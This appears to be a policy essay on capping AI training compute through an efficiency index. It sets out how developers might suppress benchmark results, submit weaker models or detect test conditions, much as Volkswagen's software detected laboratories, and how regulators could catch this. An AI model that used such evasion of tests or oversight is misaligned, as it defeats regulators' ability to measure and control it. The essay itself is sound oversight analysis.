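The standard error of 0.12 holds only if tasks improve independently, but tasks in one field tend to improve together because a new training method helps with all of them. Suppose the published tasks come from five fields, ten from each, the held-back tasks come from five other fields, and gains within a field have a correlation of 0.2. Fifty tasks then carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.20, and the gap of 0.33 is only 1.6 standard errors. Drawing equal numbers from the same fields for both sets removes most of this problem, because a new method then helps both.

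Uneven sets also penalise honest companies that specialise. If 15 published tasks but only 5 held-back tasks are medical, a programming company whose medical results don't change will show a gap of 0.22, enough to trigger an investigation. A random split makes this imbalance unlikely but doesn't rule it out, so the regulator should check the split before publishing anything.

Leaks have the opposite effect, because developers may train on published tasks, deliberately or not, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. If this doubles the measured gain on a fifth of the published tasks, their average rises by 0.14, and the gap from suppressing 30% of them shrinks to 0.19, just under the threshold.

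A clear gap justifies an inspection but not a fine, because it does not prove manipulation. With five honest developers, there is a 23% chance that at least one crosses the test's threshold in a given year. If one developer in ten suppresses 30% of the published tasks, about a third of the developers that the test flags will be innocent.

The most serious weakness of comparing the two sets is that it misses suppression affecting both, such as filtering chemistry out of the training data or submitting a weaker model. If the submitted model shows a gain of 2x on every task and the developer's best model would show 3x, there is no gap between the sets, and the cap is 1.5 times too loose. To detect this, the regulator has to look at the models the developer sells or uses internally.

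### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's fraud came to light because researchers tested its cars outside the official laboratory. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that advises governments on vehicle emissions, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust from diesel cars on American roads. The ICCT expected good results and hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet America's stricter limits on nitrogen oxides.

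The engineers fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them in California, also taking the Passat to Seattle and back. Both Volkswagens met the emissions limit in a California Air Resources Board laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road, which made faulty instruments or ordinary traffic an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagens' results.

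The university published its results in May 2014, but establishing fraud took another 16 months. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled about half a million cars for a software update. The Californian regulator tested updated cars the following spring and found little improvement. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. Its software had used the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was in a laboratory, and had switched the emissions controls fully on only then.

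Within a week of announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under any conditions that drivers could reasonably meet. Officials refused to say what the new tests would be. The European Union required road tests for new models from September 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, to allow for varying conditions and imprecise instruments. Regulators need some tolerance, but a manufacturer can cheat within it.

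A compute regulator could copy the road test by buying the developer's product like any other customer. It would run held-back tasks through the accounts of ordinary businesses, mixed in with their usual work, because a developer could recognise a government account as easily as Volkswagen's software detected a laboratory. If the product did better than the submitted model, the regulator would use the product's score and ask how much compute went into training it.

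Some of the difference might arise without any manipulation, because a product often has more tools and more time to answer than a model under test. Similarly, even cars without cheating software burn more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. Running the same comparison on every developer would show how large the usual difference is, as the BMW did. But the regulator would be looking for much smaller effects than the ICCT found, and an overrun factor of 1.39 is much easier to miss than emissions at 35 times the legal limit. Buying the product also provides no evidence about models that a developer keeps for its own use.

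### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders rarely learn much about those internal models. The fullest account so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

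Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR's list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by type of work, staff numbers, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR had to take the recorded scores as Anthropic supplied them because it didn't test the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never asked to test them.

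The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The method fits one straight line to the scores before a given date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

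The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and ignores other choices in the analysis, such as which models to include. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that changing the method moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed.

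The estimate also depended on unreleased models. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same, and that the internal models rule this out.

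Outsiders had tried to measure the trend from public data. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant had to read Anthropic's scores off a graph because the company had not published the numbers.

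The most important finding for an efficiency index is that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, a conclusion METR was confident in. If capability growth speeds up and compute growth doesn't, algorithmic efficiency must be growing faster. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

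The figures from the *Rosetta Stone* paper give a rough idea of how much faster efficiency would have to improve to explain a faster-moving frontier. Of the 0.55 units that the frontier gained each year, a 6x gain in efficiency accounts for about 0.30 and additional compute for the other 0.25. At 1.9 times that pace, the yearly gain would be about 1.05 units. If compute still contributed 0.25, efficiency would have to contribute 0.80, which corresponds to a gain of about 100x a year. That estimate is too rough to use for setting a cap, because it applies a conversion based on a few LLaMA models to another company's index. But it suggests that a regulator relying on an efficiency estimate from a year or two ago could be badly wrong.

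### Public figures and internal ones

METR also reviewed part of a report that Anthropic published in August on the risks of its own models, and saw a private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

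The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's reviewers agree in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but think those models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on the study, believes it already has.

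None of this is evidence of manipulation. An estimate just below two is consistent with "not yet by a factor of 2", and METR knew of the private version only because Anthropic handed it over. No cap depended on the figure. Part of the difference also comes from timing, since the August report covered models from July and METR's data ran to October. Still, people who relied on the public figures had an outdated picture, even though the company was cooperating with its reviewers. An index built from public scores would have the same lag every year. A regulator that measured the Anthropic models on sale in early November would have missed all three models that finished training between July and October.

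Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping its competitors speed up, and Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

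McCandlish's argument would also have some force under a cap. If a regulator published the methods behind one developer's gains, other developers would adopt them, and the cap would have to fall further. But the regulator needs the estimates of algorithmic progress. It would need a legal right to the full records, and could publish the size of each gain without the method.

Legal powers would also remove some weaknesses of a voluntary study. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A regulator that can demand records doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill for access, though its staff may still hope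 for a job with a developer.

### What a developer would have to falsify

METR used several kinds of evidence that a compute regulator could also demand. They differ in what they can reveal and in how much a dishonest developer would have to fake.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | What a developer would have to falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal scores | Models stronger than the one submitted | Abilities the developer doesn't test | The results its own researchers rely on, or a second set of them |
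| Training records | The compute behind each score, and unregistered runs | Compute wasted on purpose | Logs, chip inventories and electricity bills, consistently |
| Small-scale replication | Whether a method saves compute, even if no finished model uses it | Methods the regulator doesn't know about, and gains that appear only at full scale | The description of the method |
| Staff testimony | Motives, shelved methods and hidden models | The size of a gain | The accounts of many people, some of whom will leave |

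Internal scores are the most direct check on a weak submission. Developers test their models constantly to decide what to do next, so a false set of scores would mislead their own researchers unless they kept a true set elsewhere. For its October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Without the raw results, such a review can find gaps in the developer's reasoning but not a false number in its data. The regulator should therefore rerun a random sample of the recorded tests on the stored models, which METR could not do.

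Training records matter because a developer can also lower the reading by overstating the compute behind an honest score. If a developer matches a base-year model with 3.3×10^25 FLOP but reports 4.6×10^25, the reading falls from 3 to 2.16, the same error as hiding the gain on three tasks in ten. The developer would have to invent 39% more computing than its chips performed, and the company that rents out the chips or supplies the electricity would have records too. A more careful developer could actually use the extra compute, for example by continuing a training run long after the model had stopped improving. Every record would then be accurate, so the regulator would have to look at the model's scores during training and ask why the run continued.

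Replication is the best check on gains that a developer keeps unused. The regulator, or a university working for it, takes a method from the developer's experiment records and trains small models with and without it. A run of 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the original cap, would take 53 of Nvidia's A100 chips about a week. But a method's savings can change with scale, as the comparison of the transformer with the LSTM showed. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^21 FLOP, 2.5 at 10^22 and 3.1 at 10^23. If the trend continued, the factor would be about 6 at 10^26, but nobody can confirm that without a full-size run. The regulator should repeat the experiment at several sizes and treat the result as a reason to question a low reading, not as a replacement for it.

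The regulator can check a reading at no cost against the results of developers outside the regime. If the reading is 2.16, reaching the base-year scores should still take 4.6×10^25 FLOP. If a foreign company reached them with 2×10^25 FLOP, the true gain would be at least 5. Such results can show that a reading is too low but can't confirm it, because the best methods may be secret. The regulator would also need to trust the foreign company's figure for its compute, which a competitor might understate.

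Staff testimony is poor evidence about quantities. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and its own estimate for the company as a whole was about two times. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticised a survey of model use for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Staff can say much more reliably whether a stronger model exists, which methods the company has stopped using, and who decided that. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and a regulator could check that claim against the experiment records.

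Testimony also helped to end Volkswagen's deception. According to the facts the company accepted in its 2017 plea agreement, managers approved a script that would have kept the software hidden at an August 2015 meeting with the Californian regulator. One employee ignored the script and told the officials that the cars behaved differently in the laboratory and on the road. A compute regulator should interview engineers without their managers present, and the law should protect those who volunteer information, because a developer can rewrite a log more easily than it can silence everyone who has read it.

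## Setting the cap when the reading is in doubt

Volkswagen admitted its deception 16 months after researchers published the evidence. A regulator that sets a cap every year can't wait that long, so it sometimes has to set the cap before it knows whether developers held back.

### Three caps for one reading

Suppose the reading is 2.16, as in the running example, and a gap between published and held-back tasks has made the regulator suspicious. If developers hid the gain on three tasks, the true gain is 3 and the reading is 1.39 times too low. If they didn't, the reading is right. The regulator can accept the reading, correct it in full, or correct it according to the probability p that developers held back. If r is the size of the suspected error, the last rule is

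corrected reading = reading × r^p

This averages the logarithms of the two possible gains. At a probability of 40%, the corrected reading is 2.16 × 1.39^0.4, or 2.46.

| Rule | Cap (FLOP) | If developers held back | If they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the reading | 4.6×10^25 | 1.39 times too loose | Correct |
| Correct by probability | 4.1×10^25 | 1.22 times too loose | 12% too tight |
| Correct in full | 3.3×10^25 | Correct | 28% too tight |

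The probability that a flagged developer is guilty depends on a guess about how common suppression is. If one developer in 25 hides the gain on 30% of the published tasks, about 41% of the developers the comparison test flags will be guilty. If one in ten does, the share is 65%, and the same rule gives a cap of 3.7×10^25.

The middle cap is wrong in both cases, but never by much. It is the best choice if harm grows with the square of the error (measured in logarithms) and if loose and tight caps are equally harmful. If harm only grows in proportion to the error, one of the other two rules always does at least as well. Let a be the harm from a cap that is 1.39 times too loose, and b the harm from one that is too tight by the same factor. Correcting in full is then better than accepting the reading when

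p × a > (1 − p) × b

At 40%, this means that a loose cap must do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a tight one.

Proportional harm is probably the more accurate assumption for AI training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance the scores at which the company's models would gain their new abilities, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that OpenAI may not be testing for the next abilities. If a dangerous ability could appear at any level of effective compute, each small increase adds roughly the same chance of reaching it.

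A loose cap also does harm that is harder to undo, because the regulator can raise a cap that was too tight but can't recall every copy of a model that a developer should not have trained. But a tight cap delays useful products and may push developers to countries outside the regime. I expect most supporters of a cap would accept the ratio of 1.5, since their aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

Neither error is large in a single year, since 1.39 times the compute is worth about five weeks of frontier progress by the rough conversion used earlier. But if the regulator accepts every reading it can't disprove, developers can safely repeat the same suppression each year.

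### Medicare's presumed correction

Lawmakers can also settle the correction in advance. The United States does this in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The programme had 34.9 million members in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

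Medicare pays private insurers more for members whose records show more illness. In 2022, it would have paid $8,010 a year for a typical 80-year-old man with diabetes, and $11,630 if his records also showed vascular disease. Insurers therefore search old medical charts for unreported conditions and send staff to assess members at home. Doctors in traditional Medicare, which mostly pays them by procedure, have little reason to record every condition. Developers who supply the data for a compute index would also gain from a distorted result, although they would push the figure down rather than up.

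Since 2010, Congress has required the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, to reduce the risk scores of all Medicare Advantage members to offset this. According to a letter from MedPAC (2026) to CMS, the cut was 3.41% until 2013. A legal minimum of about 4.9% took effect in 2014 and rose to about 5.9% by 2018, where it has stayed. The cut applies both to insurers that commit fraud and to those that simply keep fuller records, and CMS doesn't have to show that any insurer exaggerated.

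For 2026, MedPAC projects that insurers' coding will raise scores about 10% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare. After the 5.9% cut, scores will still be about 4% too high, which will cost $22 billion. A 9.3% cut would close the gap. CMS can cut more than the 5.9% minimum but never has, and it proposed 5.9% again for 2027. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, complained that the agency was "doing the bare minimum".

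The gap was much larger in 2023, when coding raised scores by 17% and the same cut left them 10% too high. It shrank mainly because CMS changed which diagnoses raise payments, removing or limiting those that insurers recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did. That change lowered scores most for the insurers that had inflated them most. A compute regulator should likewise use a correction only until it has replaced the tasks that developers are suppressing.

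### The insurers' objections

Insurers dispute the size of the gap. The insurer-backed Better Medicare Alliance (2026) cites a report that MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024 nearly quadrupled under a new method, though the programme had not changed. *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare*, from the insurers' trade association AHIP, argues that CMS's own analysis undermines MedPAC's 2025 figures. Becker's' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* reports that CMS leaders also published differing estimates in 2026. MedPAC's chair defended its work at an insurers' event in September (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

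The insurers have a point about uncertainty. In one year, MedPAC lowered its coding estimate for 2025 from 16% to 12%, mostly because of new data. Official estimates also differ on the programme's total extra cost, which reflects both coding and insurers attracting people who need less care than their scores predict. MedPAC puts it at 14%, while the Congressional Budget Office projects 5% to 10%, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). But MedPAC cites several recent studies that used other methods and found slightly more inflated coding than it does, and even its lowered estimates are well above what a 5.9% cut can offset.

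Insurers also object that patients bear the cost of lower payments. AHIP (2026) warned that the government's plans for 2027 could raise premiums by $23 a month or halve some dental and vision benefits. It was criticising the whole package, including nearly flat rates and a new risk model, not the 5.9% cut itself. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy, cites evidence that when the risk model last changed, insurers absorbed more than three-quarters of their lost revenue and left benefits and premiums largely unchanged.

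The lobbying worked. CMS raised payments for 2027 by 2.48% instead of the 0.09% it had first proposed, and paused the new risk model, according to The Week's *Medicare Advantage*. Developers would probably make similar arguments about jobs and products each time a regulator proposed a correction. A minimum written into law protects the correction from this yearly pressure, but CMS has also treated Medicare's minimum as a maximum. The remaining gap has tended to grow when policy hasn't changed (Brookings 2026).

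### Who pays for a uniform correction

A uniform correction penalizes honest firms for what others did. MedPAC found that in 2024 about half of insurers, covering 16% of members, lost money because they had inflated their scores by less than the 5.9% cut or not at all. Among the ten largest insurers, coding ranged from about 8% below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. An insurer at the top of that range still has scores 13% too high after the cut. Raising the cut to 9.3% would take more from honest insurers and still leave the worst with inflated scores.

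A compute cap would have the same problem. Suppose the law presumes that every reading is 1.39 times too low. If developers honestly show a gain of 3x, the regulator treats it as 4.2x and sets the cap at 2.4×10^25 FLOP, which is 28% too low. If they hide the gain on three tasks, they get the correct cap of 3.3×10^25 FLOP.

Suppression loosens the cap by a factor of 1.39 with or without the presumption. But the presumption removes a reason to abstain, because honest reporting no longer leads to a fair cap. Managers who would refuse to cheat for an advantage may be willing to cheat to offset a rule that already treats them as cheats. Similarly, an insurer would have to raise its scores by 6.3% just to offset the cut, though MedPAC's figures don't show whether the cut has led any insurer to do so.

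### A smaller correction for developers that admit auditors

The regulator can answer this objection by making the correction smaller for developers that give auditors access to their internal scores, training records and staff. All developers would share the same reading, but each one's cap would include its own correction.

MedPAC has recommended a similar arrangement since 2019. CMS would withhold part of each insurer's payment and refund it in full to those whose records of patient visits met standards of completeness and accuracy.

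Suppose two of five developers have hidden methods that make them 1.39 times more efficient than the common reading shows, and the regulator doesn't know which two. Without audits, it would correct everyone's cap by 1.39^0.4, or 1.14. If the three honest developers admit auditors, the regulator can leave their caps uncorrected and apply the full 1.39 to the two that refuse. Refusing then puts a developer at a disadvantage, because it gives the regulator good reason to suspect hidden methods.

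With the invented figures used earlier, a cap 1.39 times looser is worth $300 million to a developer next year, so avoiding a correction of 1.14 is worth about $120 million. An honest developer will admit auditors if doing so costs it less than $120 million. The staff time costs little, judging by METR's small team at Anthropic. The bigger concern is that a competitor might learn the developer's methods, and a firm with valuable secrets might refuse for that reason alone. The regulator therefore shouldn't treat refusal as proof of suppression.

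Auditors also miss things, so a small correction should still apply to audited developers. With a correction of 1.05, a reading of 2.16 would give an audited developer a cap of 4.4×10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.3×10^25 for one that refused. The discount should depend on what the auditors saw, so a developer that withheld its training records or dropped a planned check shouldn't get the same cap as one that gave full access.

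### When a fine deters

A correction limits the damage from suppression, while a fine is meant to prevent it. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. In its simplest form, his rule is that a fine deters only if

chance of a fine × size of the fine > gain from the offence

A small chance of punishment therefore requires a very large fine. The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which a looser cap is worth $270 million today and failing three known tasks loses $200 million in sales.

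| Method of suppression | Net gain | Chance of a fine | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing known tasks, if a suspicious gap is enough for a fine | $70 million | 84% | $83 million |
| Failing known tasks, if inspectors prove intent in one flagged case in five | $70 million | 17% | about $420 million |
| Submitting a weaker model, if inspectors prove it one time in fifty | $270 million | 2% | $13.5 billion |

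The option in the first row isn't realistic, because a suspicious gap can't justify a fine on its own. Requiring proof of intent multiplies the necessary fine by five, since a developer can claim that it concentrated on other work. A weaker submission doesn't reduce the developer's sales and leaves less evidence, and few courts would impose a $13.5 billion fine over low test scores.

Actual penalties can be smaller than the gain from manipulation, as a Medicare case suggests. In January 2026 the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that it had added about half a million diagnoses to patients' records from 2009 to 2018 (KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (2026)). The Justice Department called this a record settlement, but it was only about 56% of the roughly $1 billion that the diagnoses had allegedly brought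 in, and it came at least seven years after the last of them. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing, and the government might have won less in court. But on those terms, even an insurer that was certain of being caught would have made a profit.

A regulator can improve the odds by fining developers, without having to prove motive, for failing to register a model, submitting one that isn't their best, or reporting false compute figures. Inspectors can establish these offences from records. But a developer that builds suppression into every model it trains may commit none of them, and the regulator then has to rely on the correction.

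### A minimum yearly cut

The law can also limit the effect of suppression by requiring the cap to fall by at least a preset factor each year, whatever the reading. A reasonable starting point for that factor is the low end of the historical estimates, which is 1.8x a year in Ho and colleagues' interval for pre-training. The table shows the cap after three years with no minimum and with minimums of 1.8x and 2.5x.

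| Minimum yearly cut | True gain 3x, all tasks suppressed | True gain 3x, three tasks in ten suppressed | True gain 1.5x, no suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 times too loose | 2.7 times too loose | Correct |
| 1.8x | 4.6 times too loose | 2.7 times too loose | 42% too tight |
| 2.5x | 1.7 times too loose | 1.7 times too loose | 78% too tight |

The lower minimum protects against the worst case. It does nothing about partial suppression, but developers gain nothing further by hiding more than about 46% of the basket when the true gain is 3x. The stricter minimum also reduces the error from partial suppression, but has a much larger downside if progress slows.

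If the true gain were 1.5x a year but the law assumed a minimum of 2.5x, developers could train with only 6.4×10^24 FLOP after three years, when the correct cap would be 3.0×10^25. They would have to build weaker models than the cap was meant to allow, even though nobody had cheated. The proportional gap would widen every year, and so would the pressure to repeal the law.

Progress may slow or, as Pachocki thinks possible, surge from 2027. In a surge, a preset minimum for the yearly gain would be too low. If the true gain were 10x in a year and developers suppressed performance on every task, a minimum of 1.8x would leave the cap 5.6 times too loose. A minimum does help when a measure can no longer track progress, as may happen with perplexity once scores near their floor.

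Because progress is uneven, the minimum should apply to the total efficiency gain since the base year. Suppose measured efficiency rises 4x in one year and 1.2x in the next, for a total of 4.8x. A minimum of 1.8x applied to each year separately would replace the 1.2x with 1.8x and divide the cap by 7.2, making it a third too low. Applied to the total, the minimum is 1.8 × 1.8, or about 3.2x. The measured 4.8x is higher, so the cap is divided by 4.8.

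The experience of CMS suggests that the law should require the regulator to set the cap at the lower of the two figures, the one from the index or the one from the minimum, so that officials can't settle for the minimum when the index gives a lower cap. The law should also let developers apply for relief when they believe progress has really slowed. They would have to open their records to auditors, and the regulator would suspend the minimum only if the auditors found no unused methods or stronger models.
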